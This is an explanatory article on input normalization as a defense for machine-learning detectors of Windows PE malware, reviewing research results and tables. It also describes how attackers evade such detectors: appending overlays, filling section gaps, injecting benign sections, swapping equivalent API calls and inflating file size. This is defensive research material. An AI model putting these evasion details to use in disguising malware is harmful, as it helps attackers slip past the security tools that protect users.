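# Input normalization against reusable malware transformations, and how attackers adapt

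## What is a reusable malware transformation, and where in a file does it act?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or locking files and demanding a ransom. Antivirus products long detected it mainly by signature, which means comparing a file with a database of known malware. This method only catches what is in the database, so vendors have added machine-learning models, which learn from large numbers of labelled files and can flag a program that nobody has seen before.

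An attacker can alter a malicious file so that these models classify it as benign, without changing how the program behaves. Input normalization is a defense in which a preliminary step, the normalizer, removes or resets the parts of the file where such changes usually sit, so the model receives only the cleaned version. Much of the research concerns Windows, where most malware is found. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites Kaspersky's count of 360,000 malicious files a day at the end of 2020, over 90% of them in the Portable Executable (PE) format, the format of Windows programs.

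A detector can examine a PE file without running it, which is static detection, or run it in an isolated environment and record what it does, which is dynamic detection. Dynamic detection is slower. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) puts signature matching at hundredths of a second per file, a static model at fractions of a second and a dynamic model at several seconds. Commercial products appear to run the faster stages first and pass on only the files that those stages leave undecided. Some malware also evades dynamic detection by recognizing the test environment and doing nothing malicious there. Normalization belongs to the static stage because bytes that a program never uses don't affect its behavior.

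### The parts of a PE file

A PE file opens with the DOS header and DOS stub, left over from MS-DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows. If someone starts the program under MS-DOS, the stub prints a message saying it cannot run there. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial EXEmples* that the loader, the part of the operating system that reads a program file and places it in memory to run, needs only six bytes from this area: the letters MZ at the start and a four-byte pointer to the real header. The rest is a free region, meaning that anyone can change its bytes without changing what the program does.

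The PE header follows, with the processor type and the number of sections. The optional header comes next, which every executable needs despite its name. It holds the address of the first instruction, various sizes and alignment rules, and pointers to further structures such as the import table, which lists the library functions that the program uses. The loader acts on most of this information, but not all. In *Lost in the Loader*, Nisi, Graziano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed by hand the checks that the loaders of Windows XP, 7 and 10 perform. They found no check on the fields that the specification defines as the required operating-system version, although the loaders do check a similar pair of fields, the subsystem version.

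The section table comes next and lists each section's name, position in the file, address in memory and permissions. By convention, code sits in a section named ".text" and initialized data in ".data", but these names are only labels that an attacker can rewrite.

The sections hold the program itself, with gaps between them. Microsoft's reference for section headers requires a section's size on disk to be a multiple of the "file alignment", a number in the optional header. If that number is 512 and the code takes up 1,300 bytes, the section occupies 1,536 bytes on disk, and the compiler fills the last 236 with zeros that no instruction depends on. Larger gaps can lie between two sections, because the loader finds each section by the position in its table entry and skips any part of the file that no entry covers.

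A file may contain data after its last section. This data is called the overlay, and the loader does not map it into memory. Digital signatures are usually stored there too. Microsoft's *Figure 2 IMAGE_DATA_DIRECTORY Values* gives their location as a file offset rather than a memory address because Windows never maps them. The space around a signature has legitimate uses. For example, according to Microsoft's *understanding pe signatures*, some services write metadata into software installers after signing. This works because the hash behind the signature excludes the table that holds the signature.

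Whether Windows maps part of a file into memory does not determine whether that part is free to modify. Windows maps the DOS header along with the other headers but uses only six of its bytes, so the rest are free. It does not map an overlay, but a program can open its own file and read the overlay, as self-extracting installers do, and in such a program the overlay is not free.

The loader also maps the overlay when a file declares a section alignment smaller than a page of memory. In that case, all three loaders that Nisi and colleagues studied copy the entire file into memory unchanged, whatever the section table contains. Such files are rare. Nisi and colleagues found 301 in twelve days of submissions to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, in October 2020, when it was receiving about three million Windows executables a week. Still, a normalizer that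 relies on the section table will mishandle some files. Nisi and colleagues conclude more generally that there is no single correct way to parse a PE file, since even the three versions of Windows parse some files differently.

### How a static detector turns a file into a score

Some static detectors learn features directly from a file's raw bytes. The best known is MalConv, a neural network for sequences of over two million bytes, which Raff, Barker and colleagues introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017). The network needs a fixed-length input. According to *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), MalConv truncates longer files and pads shorter ones with zeros. It then replaces each byte with a vector of eight learned numbers, because the numerical distance between two byte values has no meaning by itself.

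The next layer divides the file into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each window. Write a(i, j) for the response of filter j to window i. A step called global max pooling then keeps a single number for each filter, its largest response anywhere in the file:

m(j) = max over i of a(i, j)

The last layers turn these 128 numbers into a probability that the file is malware, and at 0.5 or above the verdict is "malware".

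Raff and colleagues had good reason to discard the position of each response. The contents of a PE file can appear in almost any order, and when a legitimate program contains malicious code, a few telling bytes must affect the result despite the many harmless ones around them. But this design also leaves room for attack. Bytes added to a file cannot lower any response that the program's own windows produced, but wherever they are placed, they can raise the values that training has tied to benign software. Demetrio and colleagues report a suggestion that ignoring location causes much of MalConv's fragility.

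Later raw-byte detectors differ in architecture and in the file sizes they accept. *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024) notes that MalConv2 raised the file size limit from 2 to 16 megabytes, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes the later move to Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

The other approach starts from features that experts chose. EMBER, published in 2018, is a dataset drawn from 1.1 million files and a method for turning a PE file into a list of numbers. The list covers header fields, imported and exported functions, section properties, statistics on readable strings, and histograms of byte values. In EMBER's second version, the list has 2,381 entries. A set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it, turns the list into a score. Researchers usually report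 such a model's detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, meaning the share of malware it detects when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags only a stated share of benign files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) repeats the EMBER team's figure for the original model, a detection rate of about 93% with less than 0.1% false positives.

Both kinds of detector read bytes that have no effect on execution. MalConv reads everything up to its length limit. EMBER computes its histograms and string counts over the whole file, including the overlay, so adding text from a harmless program changes them even if the loader never reads that text. The newer feature set in *EMBER2024* (2025) covers more of these bytes, with 2,568 entries in all, including new features for the DOS header and the signature. It also records 88 kinds of parsing error and warning,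 which may help against clumsy tampering.

The unused or barely used parts of a file carry evidence because they often show which tools built it, and training rewards a model for any pattern that separates malware from benign files, even one unrelated to what the program does. Raff and colleagues compared MalConv with a network that saw only the PE header. The header-only network had higher balanced accuracy on test files from public sources (90.8% against 88.1%) but lower balanced accuracy on files from an antivirus company (83.7% against 89.6%). Even MalConv, which received the whole file, drew 58 to 61% of the information it used from the header in the 224 files they inspected. A defender who blanks out headers therefore removes information the model was using, and will have to measure the effect on accuracy.

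Raw-byte models also avoid the work of parsing, but adding a normalizer brings that work back. Raff and colleagues wanted to avoid parsing because malware often breaks the rules of the format and a robust parser takes a lot of work to build and maintain.

### One change for one sample, or one for many

Unlike a photograph slightly altered to fool an image classifier, which is still a photograph, a program altered to fool one of these detectors may crash or run without doing its damage. Ling and colleagues therefore require that a changed file keep to the PE format, still execute, and still be malicious in the same way. They add that computing a list of features that would fool the model is not enough, since there may be no working program with those features. The attacker has to start with edits that are safe for the program and then check how they affect the model's output, and the free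 regions are the obvious place to make those edits.

Demetrio and colleagues give the general form. Let z be a malicious program, and let h(z, t) be the same program after an edit with content t, for example t appended as an overlay. Let φ convert a file into numbers, and let f be the model that converts those numbers into a score. The attacker searches for the t that minimizes f(φ(h(z, t))) and succeeds once the score drops below the detection threshold. In their experiments, they ran this search separately for each program, so each had its own t. Changing roughly 2% of the input bytes was enough to evade most of the classifiers they tested.

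A reusable transformation is a fixed change, or a short fixed sequence of changes, that lets many different malware samples evade a detector and still work. In the notation above, a single t must bring the score below the threshold for most programs z, including programs that were not used to find t. The idea comes from image recognition. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that adding the same very small pattern to different natural images made a deep network misclassify most of them, and that the pattern often worked on other networks too.

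With malware, the attacker searches over edits to the file instead of pixel values. The attacker tries short sequences of safe edits on a whole collection of samples and favors the sequence that gets the largest share of them past the detector. Once this search is done, disguising each new sample takes almost no work, whereas a change that fits only one sample has to be worked out again for the next.

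A transformation's reusability should be tested on more than the files used to find it, because it may fool the detector only on those files. To guard against this, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) applies each universal perturbation to every malware sample in the initial training set, including those unknown to the attacker, and averages over 30 runs.

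Reuse also limits where a recipe can act. Every PE file has a DOS header and an end where data can be appended, so a fixed block of content can go in either place in nearly any sample, if its length permits. The gaps inside sections vary from file to file, so a block that fits one program may be too long for another. A recipe can also create its own space through section injection, which adds a new, properly declared section, usually filled with content from benign programs. The loader maps this section like any other. Packing compresses or encrypts the program so that its real code appears only in memory when it runs, which changes most of what a static detector examines.

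The table lists these regions with the normalization steps that address them. One step, slicing, keeps only the statements that can affect a chosen operation, such as sending data over the network.

| Region | What an attacker can change there | Does the loader map it? | Normalization step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOS header and stub | Everything except the letters MZ and the pointer to the PE header | Yes, with the other headers, but it uses only six bytes | Header sanitization |
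| PE and optional headers | Fields that the loader does not check, such as the operating-system version | Yes | Header sanitization |
| Section table | Section names | Yes, with the other headers | Header sanitization |
| Import table | Additional functions; removing existing ones would break the program | Yes, and it loads the libraries listed there | No simple reset; slicing can leave unused imports out of account |
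| Padding at the end of a section | The filler bytes | Often, together with the rest of the section | Gap resetting |
| Space that no section entry covers | All of it | Normally not | Gap resetting |
| Existing code and data | Their stored form, through packing | Yes | Unpacking |
| Added section | All of its content | Yes | No simple reset; slicing can drop code that has no effect |
| Overlay | All of it, unless the program reads its own file | Normally not | Overlay removal |

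Several of these steps work without any knowledge of the attacker's recipe. Overlay removal deletes appended bytes whether an optimizer chose them for one sample or someone copied the same block into thousands. The added section and the import table are harder to clean because the loader treats the attacker's content there as part of the program. This leaves open whether removing the place where a recipe acts is enough to defeat it.

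## When does normalizing a file make a detector immune to a transformation?

Removing the part of a file that a transformation changes defeats the transformation completely if the original and altered files are identical after normalization. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues built a theory on this observation in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (NeurIPS 2022). They worked out which changes a normalizer can cancel and how much accuracy is lost as a result, then tested the idea on malware detection and on identifying who wrote a program.

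### An attacker with a list of permitted changes

Studies of image classifiers usually allow the attacker only small changes, because a heavily altered picture no longer shows the same thing. This limit makes little sense for malware, since a malicious program bundled with an entire video game will still steal passwords. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the attacker by the kinds of changes available, regardless of their size.

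A relation R is a set of pairs (x, x′) where the attacker can turn file x into file x′ in one step. For example, R might contain every pair of files that differ only in their overlay. We write x →* x′ if the attacker can turn x into x′ by chaining any number of permitted steps, and T(x) is the set of all files the attacker can reach from x. A relational attacker may submit any file in T(x) and knows the model, its parameters and every defense around it, including the normalizer.

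Wang and colleagues assume that the defender knows R too. Real defenders never have a complete list of what attackers can do, but proving anything about a defense requires a known set of changes. Every guarantee below therefore holds for a particular R and does not cover an attacker who finds a change outside it.

A classifier f is robust at x if it gives every file in T(x) the same label as x. Its robust accuracy is the share of files at which it is both robust and correct. This measure is strict because one misclassified variant among billions makes the file count as a failure. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered files that f labels correctly.

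### Why a shared normal form is enough

The defender trains the model on normal forms and also converts each new file to its normal form N(x) before the model reads it, so the verdict on x is f(N(x)). If the altered file x′ has the same normal form as x, then

f(N(x′)) = f(N(x))

because f receives the same input both times. The argument works for a neural network or a set of decision trees, however the defender trained it and however much the attacker knows about it. It also applies to reusable transformations. If adding content t to any program z leaves N(z) unchanged, the recipe fails on every sample at once, and searching for a better t is pointless.

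A normalizer that returned an empty file for every input would make the detector perfectly robust but useless. The normalizer should map files to the same output when the attacker can interchange them, and otherwise as rarely as possible. Mapping too many other files together erases differences between malicious and benign programs. The attacker can still change the detector's input if some interchangeable files have different outputs.

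Wang and colleagues use equivalence groups to determine when normalization makes a detector immune to a transformation. Two files belong to the same group if the attacker can convert each into the other, so that x →* x′ and x′ →* x both hold. A file with no partner forms its own group. The normalizer maps every file in a group to the same fixed member of that group.

Suppose a program makes n calls to Windows functions, and each call has k interchangeable versions. The attacker can choose a version for each call separately, which gives kⁿ variants. With 20 calls and three versions each, that is about 3.5 billion programs that all do the same thing. They form one equivalence group because the attacker can reverse any swap. A normalizer that replaces each call with its alphabetically first version makes at most 20 replacements per program and returns the same normal form for all 3.5 billion.

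The usual alternative is adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly alters the training samples to fool the current model and then trains the model on the results. It works best if the defender finds the most damaging variant of each sample, which here means searching 3.5 billion candidates. Wang and colleagues prove that this search is PSPACE-hard for relations in general, which computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-hard search that arises with images.

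### What Theorem 1 promises

Normalization does not lower the highest achievable robust accuracy, even though merging files discards information (Theorem 1). Among the classifiers with the highest possible robust accuracy on the original files, at least one gives the same label to all members of each equivalence group, and a classifier that sees only normal forms can reproduce it exactly.

To prove this, suppose f gives different labels to two members of a group, a and b. Since a and b convert into each other, an attacker who can reach one from some file can also reach the other. The attacker can then choose between two labels, so f is already not robust at that file. Changing b's label to match a's therefore cannot reduce robust accuracy at any file.

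The theorem concerns the best possible classifier. A network trained on a limited number of files may perform worse, with or without a normalizer. Normalization can also make a good classifier easier to learn. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues construct a labeling rule over five API calls (calls to functions that the operating system or a library provides), two of which are interchangeable. No linear model can reproduce this rule, because a linear model adds one weight per call and so counts the interchangeable pair twice when a program uses both. Once the pair is merged into a single feature, a linear model can label every case correctly.

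### What normalization costs

How much accuracy the defender loses depends on which files the relation connects. If the attacker can turn x into x′ and both are usually malware, giving them the same label doesn't reduce accuracy.

Clean accuracy falls when two interchangeable files usually have different labels. An earlier version of the same work, *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020), gives a hypothetical example in which file-compression tools look just like ransomware to a static detector. The tools' developers agree to put a secret, meaningless pattern in their programs, and a model trained on these files learns to classify files with the pattern as benign, which works until a ransomware author copies the pattern.

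Suppose that 70% of the files are compression tools with the pattern and 30% are ransomware without it. A classifier that relies on the pattern has a clean accuracy of 100% but a robust accuracy of zero, since anyone can add or delete the pattern. A normalizer that strips the pattern makes all the files look alike, so the best remaining choice is to label them all benign. This gives 70% clean and robust accuracy. By Theorem 1, no classifier can have higher robust accuracy here, but this detector is useless because it misses all the ransomware. The defender needs better features, since normalization has only shown that the old ones were worthless against an attacker.

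PE headers pose a milder version of the same problem, because anyone can rewrite some of the header bytes that help separate today's malware from benign software.

*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao and Montasser, 2022) gives a related result for learning without an attacker. It covers tasks in which a transformation, such as rotating a photograph of a car, doesn't change the correct label. In two of the paper's three settings, a learning algorithm can reach optimal accuracy only if it distinguishes original data from transformed data, a distinction that a normalizer is designed to remove.

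When a transformation can't be reversed, making a classifier robust on every input can lower its accuracy. Suppose that x can become either y₁ or y₂, that neither can turn back, and that y₁ is usually benign while y₂ is usually malware. Wang and colleagues suggest code injection as an example, where x is an abstract function and y₁ and y₂ are versions of it written for different purposes. In the 2020 version, they assign 2% of all inputs to x and 49% to each of the others. A classifier that is robust on all three must give them the same label, so it is right about half the time. One that labels y₁ and y₂ correctly but is not robust on x has a robust accuracy of 98%.

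The 2020 version of the normalizer merged any files connected by permitted steps, regardless of the steps' direction, so it would have merged all three. This made the classifier robust to everything in R, but Wang and colleagues showed that adding a transformation to R can then lower the best achievable accuracy but never raise it. The 2022 version puts files in the same equivalence group only if each can be converted into the other, so it keeps the three apart. This preserves the best robust accuracy, but the normalizer no longer protects against one-way changes. For those, Wang and colleagues use adversarial training on the normalized files.

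### Reversible changes and one-way additions

An overlay, which is appended data that the loader does not map, fits the theory well. The attacker can add, replace or delete it without changing how the program runs. All these versions form one group, and the version with no overlay is a natural normal form.

A transformation can be reversible in this sense even if the defender cannot recover the original file. For example, overwriting the DOS stub destroys the old bytes, but the attacker could have written any bytes there, including the old ones, so all the versions are still interchangeable. The normalizer only has to write the same fixed bytes there in every file.

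The normalizer also has to find the right region and be correct that the program does not use it. If it deletes the overlay from which a self-extracting installer reads its payload, a harmless installer and a malicious one that differ only in their payload get the same normal form, and no model can then tell them apart.

Added imports are harder to handle by normalization. Suppose that a detector sees each program as the set of functions it imports, and that the attacker can only add to this set. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes this restriction as common in research. No two different sets can then be converted into each other, so every program is alone in its group and the normalizer changes nothing.

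Merging along one-way steps, as in the 2020 version, goes to the opposite extreme and forces every program to have the same label. Adding imports can bring any two programs to the same larger set, which contains the imports of both. A classifier whose label never changed under additions would have to give both programs the label of that set.

Normalization is more promising in principle when the normalizer has access to the whole program. Wang and colleagues point out that changes which preserve behavior are reversible by default, since if x′ is a valid disguise for x, then x is also a valid disguise for x′. For example, an unused import is as safe to delete as it was to add, but the normalizer first has to determine that it is unused. A list of imports doesn't show this, and analyzing the code may not establish it either.

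The same difficulty came up in early work on viruses that rewrite their own code as they spread. In *Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting*, Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues (2006) considered an instruction that puts a number into a register, one of the processor's small storage slots. A normalizer can delete the instruction as junk only if no later instruction reads the register, because otherwise the deletion changes the program. An injected section poses this problem on a larger scale, since the normalizer would have to show that nothing in the program depends on the section.

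Another way to deal with additions is to set a weaker requirement. Wang and colleagues count any change of label as a failure, including one from benign to malicious, but malware authors gain nothing from making their files look more malicious. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, therefore require only that no permitted change turns a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. If the attacker can only add features, a monotonic detector, whose maliciousness score never falls as features are added, meets this requirement.

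Gimenez and colleagues prove that any detector that is robust in their sense can be rewritten as a step that processes the features followed by a monotonic model. Their example is an attacker who replaces calls to CreateFile with calls to CreateFileEx. This lowers one count and raises the other, so a monotonic model that used the two counts separately could still be fooled. If the first step adds the counts together, the swap has no effect. This first step is effectively normalization, and it deals with swaps so that the monotonic model only has to deal with additions.

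### Why practical normalizers are approximate

Some normal forms are easy to compute. *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited* (Fortnow and Grochow, 2009) gives the example of checking whether two lists contain the same numbers by sorting both and comparing the results. But choosing one representative for each group of equivalent items can be much harder than checking whether two items are equivalent. For example, suppose two numbers count as equivalent if their squares leave the same remainder when divided by some large N. This is quick to check, but the paper shows that a fast method of picking one representative from each group would also yield a fast way to factor N. Widely used encryption depends on such factoring being hard.

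Programs are even harder to normalize, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave identically. A detector can avoid some of this difficulty because its input need not be a working program. Any description that is identical for all members of a group gives the same guarantee.

For source code, Wang and colleagues settled for a heuristic. They score each program by adding up 16 counts, such as the number of "for" loops and the number of C-style output statements. The normalizer then applies any rewriting rule that lowers the score, such as turning a "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop, until no rule can lower it further. Each rewrite lowers the score by at least one, so the process must end. The attacker's permitted changes include the reverse of each rule, so the result stays in the same equivalence group as the input.

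Two equivalent programs can still normalize to different forms if the order of the rewrites matters. According to Walenstein and colleagues, a set of rules yields a unique normal form if it always terminates and applying the rules in any order gives the same result, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary set of rules meets the second condition. When a heuristic normalizer returns different forms for equivalent files, the detector is no longer guaranteed to be immune, and the defender has to measure how much the attacker can gain.

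### The authorship experiment

Wang and colleagues measured this first on authorship attribution, the task of identifying a programmer from their code. They used 1,632 C++ files from Google's Code Jam competition, in which 204 programmers each solved the same eight problems. They trained the models on seven problems, tested them on the eighth, and averaged the results over all eight possible splits. Random guessing among the 204 programmers would be right about 0.5% of the time.

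The attack came from earlier work by Erwin Quiring and colleagues. It chooses from 42 transformations using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of edits and concentrates on the promising ones. The normalizer covered 35 of the transformations. Wang and colleagues left out function inlining, which copies a function's code into the places that call it, because it can break larger projects. They also left out renaming functions and variables to imitate another programmer, because normalizing names would erase much of the evidence of who wrote the code.

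The table shows accuracy for an LSTM (a neural network that processes a sequence step by step) and a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees). In both attack columns, the search accounts for the normalizer where there is one.

| Model | Unaltered files | Attack with covered transformations | Attack with all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no defense | 88.4% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
| LSTM, adversarial training | 76.7% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
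| LSTM, normalization | 78.7% | 71.2% | 49.9% |
| Random forest, no defense | 90.4% | 13.2% | 1.0% |
| Random forest, normalization | 76.1% | 70.5% | 37.3% |

With a perfect normalizer, the first two figures in each normalization row would be equal. The LSTM instead lost 7.5 points, which measures how far the heuristic falls short of a true normal form. It lost only 5.0 points against an attacker who ignored the normalizer, so knowing about the defense helped the attacker a little. The 2020 version also reports that the attack shifted the LSTM's input features by 61% of the size of the original feature vector without normalization and by 14% with it.

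The larger loss came from the transformations that the normalizer did not cover. When the attacker could use all 42, accuracy fell to 49.9%, and Wang and colleagues report that the search mostly chose the seven left out. The 2020 version gives the same figure for an attack restricted to those seven, so the exact setup is uncertain, but both descriptions attribute the loss to the uncovered transformations. Accuracy was still much higher than for the undefended LSTM, which attributed fewer than 1% of files correctly under the attack with all 42.

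Normalization lowered clean accuracy by 9.7 points for the LSTM and 14.3 for the random forest. Wang and colleagues consider this worthwhile if a sizable share of the inputs comes from attackers. On their figures, the normalized LSTM is more accurate overall than the unnormalized one once about one in six files is an attack, and this holds for both attack columns. That break-even point assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, which is rarely true in security.

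The comparison with adversarial training favors normalization partly because adversarial training took so much computation. Normalizing the whole dataset took less than 12 hours. Adversarial training took more than 20 days on the same 72-core machine, even though Wang and colleagues had weakened the training attack by cutting its search depth from 25 to 5 and its trial runs at each step from 50 to 10. The trained model reached about 60% accuracy against the weakened attack and 30.8% against the full one. A defender with far more computing power might narrow the gap between adversarial training and normalization.

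### The malware experiment

For malware, Wang and colleagues used Sleipnir, a dataset of Windows programs that Abdullah Al-Dujaili and colleagues had compiled. Each program appears as a list of 22,761 ones and zeros that record which API calls it uses. Wang and colleagues sampled 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign programs and kept a fifth of them for testing.

The attacker could add calls or replace a call with an equivalent one. Wang and colleagues used naming patterns to find equivalent calls. For example, memcpy exists under the same name in several libraries. Many Windows functions have one version for single-byte text and another for wide characters, with names ending in A and W respectively. Grouping the equivalents produced nearly 2,000 groups, the largest with 23 members. The normalizer replaced each group with a single feature that is 1 if the program uses any function in the group.

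This normalization handles substitutions, which are reversible, but not additions. To handle additions, Wang and colleagues also used adversarial training on the normalized features, so their best result comes from the two methods combined.

| Detector | Malware missed, unaltered | Malware missed, under attack | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial training on additions | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
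| Adversarial training on additions and substitutions | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Normalized substitutions, adversarial training on additions | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

The last two rows are the fairest test of what normalization adds, because both detectors trained against additions and differed in how they handled substitutions. Most of the evasions behind the 27.9% came from an attack that searches the combinations of calls within each equivalence group, which was too slow to include in training. Normalization makes that part of the search useless, because every combination produces the same feature. The rise from 5.0% to 5.5% was measured against three particular attack algorithms. No guarantee covers additions, so a better attack using them could still raise the figure further.

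The false positive rate of 11.9% is far too high for practical use. A scan of 10,000 benign programs would raise about 1,190 false alarms, over a hundred times as many as the original EMBER model would. Most of these would occur without normalization, since the undefended detector already flagged 10.0% of benign files. A stricter threshold would lower this rate but let more malware through, and the experiment does not show how well the defense would work at that threshold.

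Wang and colleagues also attacked the lists of ones and zeros and did not rebuild any programs. Replacing a function with its wide-character version changes only two entries in a list, but in a real program it also means converting the text passed to the function, and some of the supposed equivalents take different arguments. The attacker in the experiment may therefore have been stronger than a real one in this respect. It was weaker in another, because it could remove a call only by replacing it with an equivalent. Gimenez and colleagues note that removing an import outright requires the malware's source code, which the malware's author has but people who rent or buy it may not.

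## What do overlay removal, header sanitization and gap resetting achieve?

*Towards A Framework for Preprocessing Analysis of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Schultz and Duby, 2022) examined common ways of disguising malware and concluded that preprocessing could reduce most of the changes involved. *Burning the Adversarial Bridges* (Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured what detectors gain and lose from preprocessing. It applied three steps to program files instead of lists of API calls: cutting off the overlay, stripping header and debugging information, and overwriting the gaps between sections.

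### How each step works

Overlay removal needs only the section table. Let p(i) be the position in the file where section i starts, and s(i) its size on disk. The last section then ends at

E = max over i of (p(i) + s(i))

and the normalizer deletes everything from position E onward. It should skip entries with a size of zero, since they have no content in the file.

*Managing PE Files With Overlays* (Mertens, 2024) describes removing the overlay from a malicious program of exactly 750,000,000 bytes. The program's sections ended after 590,848 bytes, and the remaining 749 million bytes were overlay, with long runs of zeros. Attackers inflate files like this because many security tools skip very large ones. The zeros compress so well that the whole program fitted into a 1.1-megabyte archive. Removing the overlay from such a file also makes it small enough to scan.

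Header sanitization overwrites each field on a fixed list with a constant. The list can include the unused part of the DOS header and stub, the time stamp, the checksum, the required operating-system version, the section names and the debugging information. Overwriting is safer than deleting, because the section table refers to positions in the file and a deletion would shift everything after it. In *Some Malicious PE Stats*, Mertens (2026) advises analysts never to trust header metadata. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Ban, Kim and Cho (2024) list a broken checksum, renamed sections, and removed debugging data or certificates among the changes that don't stop malware from working. Since attackers can remove this information, the normalizer has to remove it from every file.

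The header fields to sanitize must be chosen carefully, because changing some of them can stop a program from being parsed or loaded. A parser needs the number of sections to read the section table, and Nisi and colleagues found that Windows 7 refuses to load a program if its declared size in memory is smaller than the position where the section table ends. Abusnaina and colleagues nevertheless include both fields among those that an attacker can change freely.

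Gap resetting writes zeros over the padding at the end of a section and over any bytes before E that belong to neither the headers nor a section. The section table also gives each section's virtual size v(i), the number of bytes it needs in memory. McMaster University's *Section table* explains that the size on disk, s(i), is rounded up to the file alignment and the virtual size is not, so s(i) can exceed v(i). When it does, the normalizer fills the last s(i) − v(i) bytes of the section with zeros.

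The table shows an invented 32-bit program of 13,584 bytes at each of the three steps. The program has a file alignment of 512 bytes, one code section and one data section.

| Part of the file | Size in bytes | What the normalizer does | Original bytes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOS header and stub | 128 | Sanitization zeros all but six bytes | 6 |
| PE header, optional header and section table | 328 | Sanitization zeros 44 bytes | 284 |
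| Rest of the header area | 56 | Gap resetting zeros it | 0 |
| Code | 1,300 | Nothing | 1,300 |
| Padding after the code | 236 | Gap resetting zeros it | 0 |
| Space that no section covers | 512 | Gap resetting zeros it | 0 |
| Data | 700 | Sanitization zeros 100 bytes of debugging information | 600 |
| Padding after the data | 324 | Gap resetting zeros it | 0 |
| Overlay | 10,000 | Overlay removal deletes it | 0 |

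The code section starts at position 512 and takes up 1,536 bytes on disk, so it ends at 2,048. The data section starts at 2,560, takes up 1,024 bytes and ends at 3,584. E is the larger of the two end positions, 3,584, so the normalizer cuts the file there and removes the 10,000 bytes that follow.

Sanitization then overwrites 266 bytes. The 44 in the main headers are the time stamp, the checksum and the operating-system version (4 bytes each), two section names (16 together), and the pointers to the debugging information and the digital signature (8 each). The signature's pointer must be overwritten because the signature was in the overlay. Gap resetting overwrites another 1,128 bytes. The detector receives 3,584 bytes, of which only 2,190 still hold their original content. An attacker cannot affect the verdict by changing the original file's other 11,394 bytes, because they are all removed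 or overwritten.

An attacker can still change the size of a gap. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) describes edits that make room for new content by moving the PE header or the sections further back in the file. If someone moves the data section of the invented program back by 512 bytes, gap resetting zeros the new space, but the cleaned file is now 4,096 bytes long and has one different entry in its section table, so it no longer has the same normal form as the original. To prevent this, the normalizer would also have to move the headers and sections to standard positions.

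### The test on real malware

Abusnaina and colleagues collected 9,000 malicious files from VirusShare, a repository of malware samples, and 8,817 benign files from default installations of Windows XP, 7, 8, 8.1 and 10. They trained their models on 6,000 benign files and on 6,000 malicious ones that first appeared between 2017 and 2019. They tested on the 3,000 malicious files from 2020 and the other 2,817 benign files. They kept only the earlier of any two malicious files with the same family and features.

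This test is hard because its malware is newer and near-copies were removed. Without any cleaning, the EMBER model detected 54.46% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate, whereas the EMBER team reported about 93% on its own data with a stricter threshold. The threshold in this test depends on only about 28 benign files (1% of 2,817), so differences of a point or two mean little.

The attacks changed the malicious test files in four ways:

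- stripping the header and debugging information
- padding the end of the file with content from Windows system files
- filling the gaps between sections with random bytes
- injecting sections from Windows system files until the program had ten sections.

None of these attacks used any information about the detector. Abusnaina and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of cleaning steps in the table below, which gives EMBER's detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

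| Cleaning | Unaltered malware | Header stripping | Padding | Random gap bytes | Section injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.46% | 7.30% | 2.37% | 52.92% | 30.73% |
| Overlay removal | 50.63% | 6.50% | 50.63% | 46.78% | 39.00% |
| Header sanitization | 33.20% | 33.20% | 0.20% | 35.65% | 17.78% |
| Gap resetting | 52.98% | 5.63% | 1.00% | 50.88% | 27.25% |
| All three | 24.53% | 24.53% | 24.53% | 5.70% | 17.46% |

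Padding lowered the detection rate from 54.46% to 2.37%. After overlay removal, the rate was 50.63% whether or not the file was padded, because the normalizer returned the same file in both cases.

The header attack also makes no difference once the defender sanitizes headers, but this is weaker evidence because the attack and the defense are the same operation, and stripping a file twice has the same effect as stripping it once. Abusnaina and colleagues did not test an attacker who forges header values instead of removing them. A sanitizer would cancel forged values in the fields on its list and miss them in any others.

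Header sanitization protected against header changes but lowered detection of unaltered malware by 21.3 points, compared with 3.8 for overlay removal and 1.5 for gap resetting. With all three steps, EMBER caught less than half as much unaltered malware as it did without them.

Abusnaina and colleagues describe the overall loss as slight, which fits the drop they report in EMBER's area under the curve, from 91.15% to 87.82%. The area under the curve is the probability that a model scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one. But it covers all possible thresholds, including many that produce far too many false alarms for practical use. At 3% false positives, detection fell from 61.56% to 36.28%.

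The choice of benign files may have made the headers look more useful than they are. All of these files came with Windows, so their headers probably have much in common, and a model could do well by learning to recognize Microsoft's software. Benign programs from thousands of different developers would have more varied headers, and sanitizing them might hurt detection less. Abusnaina and colleagues also used EMBER features to tell apart two types of malware, downloaders and spyware, with no benign files involved. All three steps together lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) only from 88.24% to 87.73%, which fits this explanation.

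### A result that conflicts with the paper's conclusion

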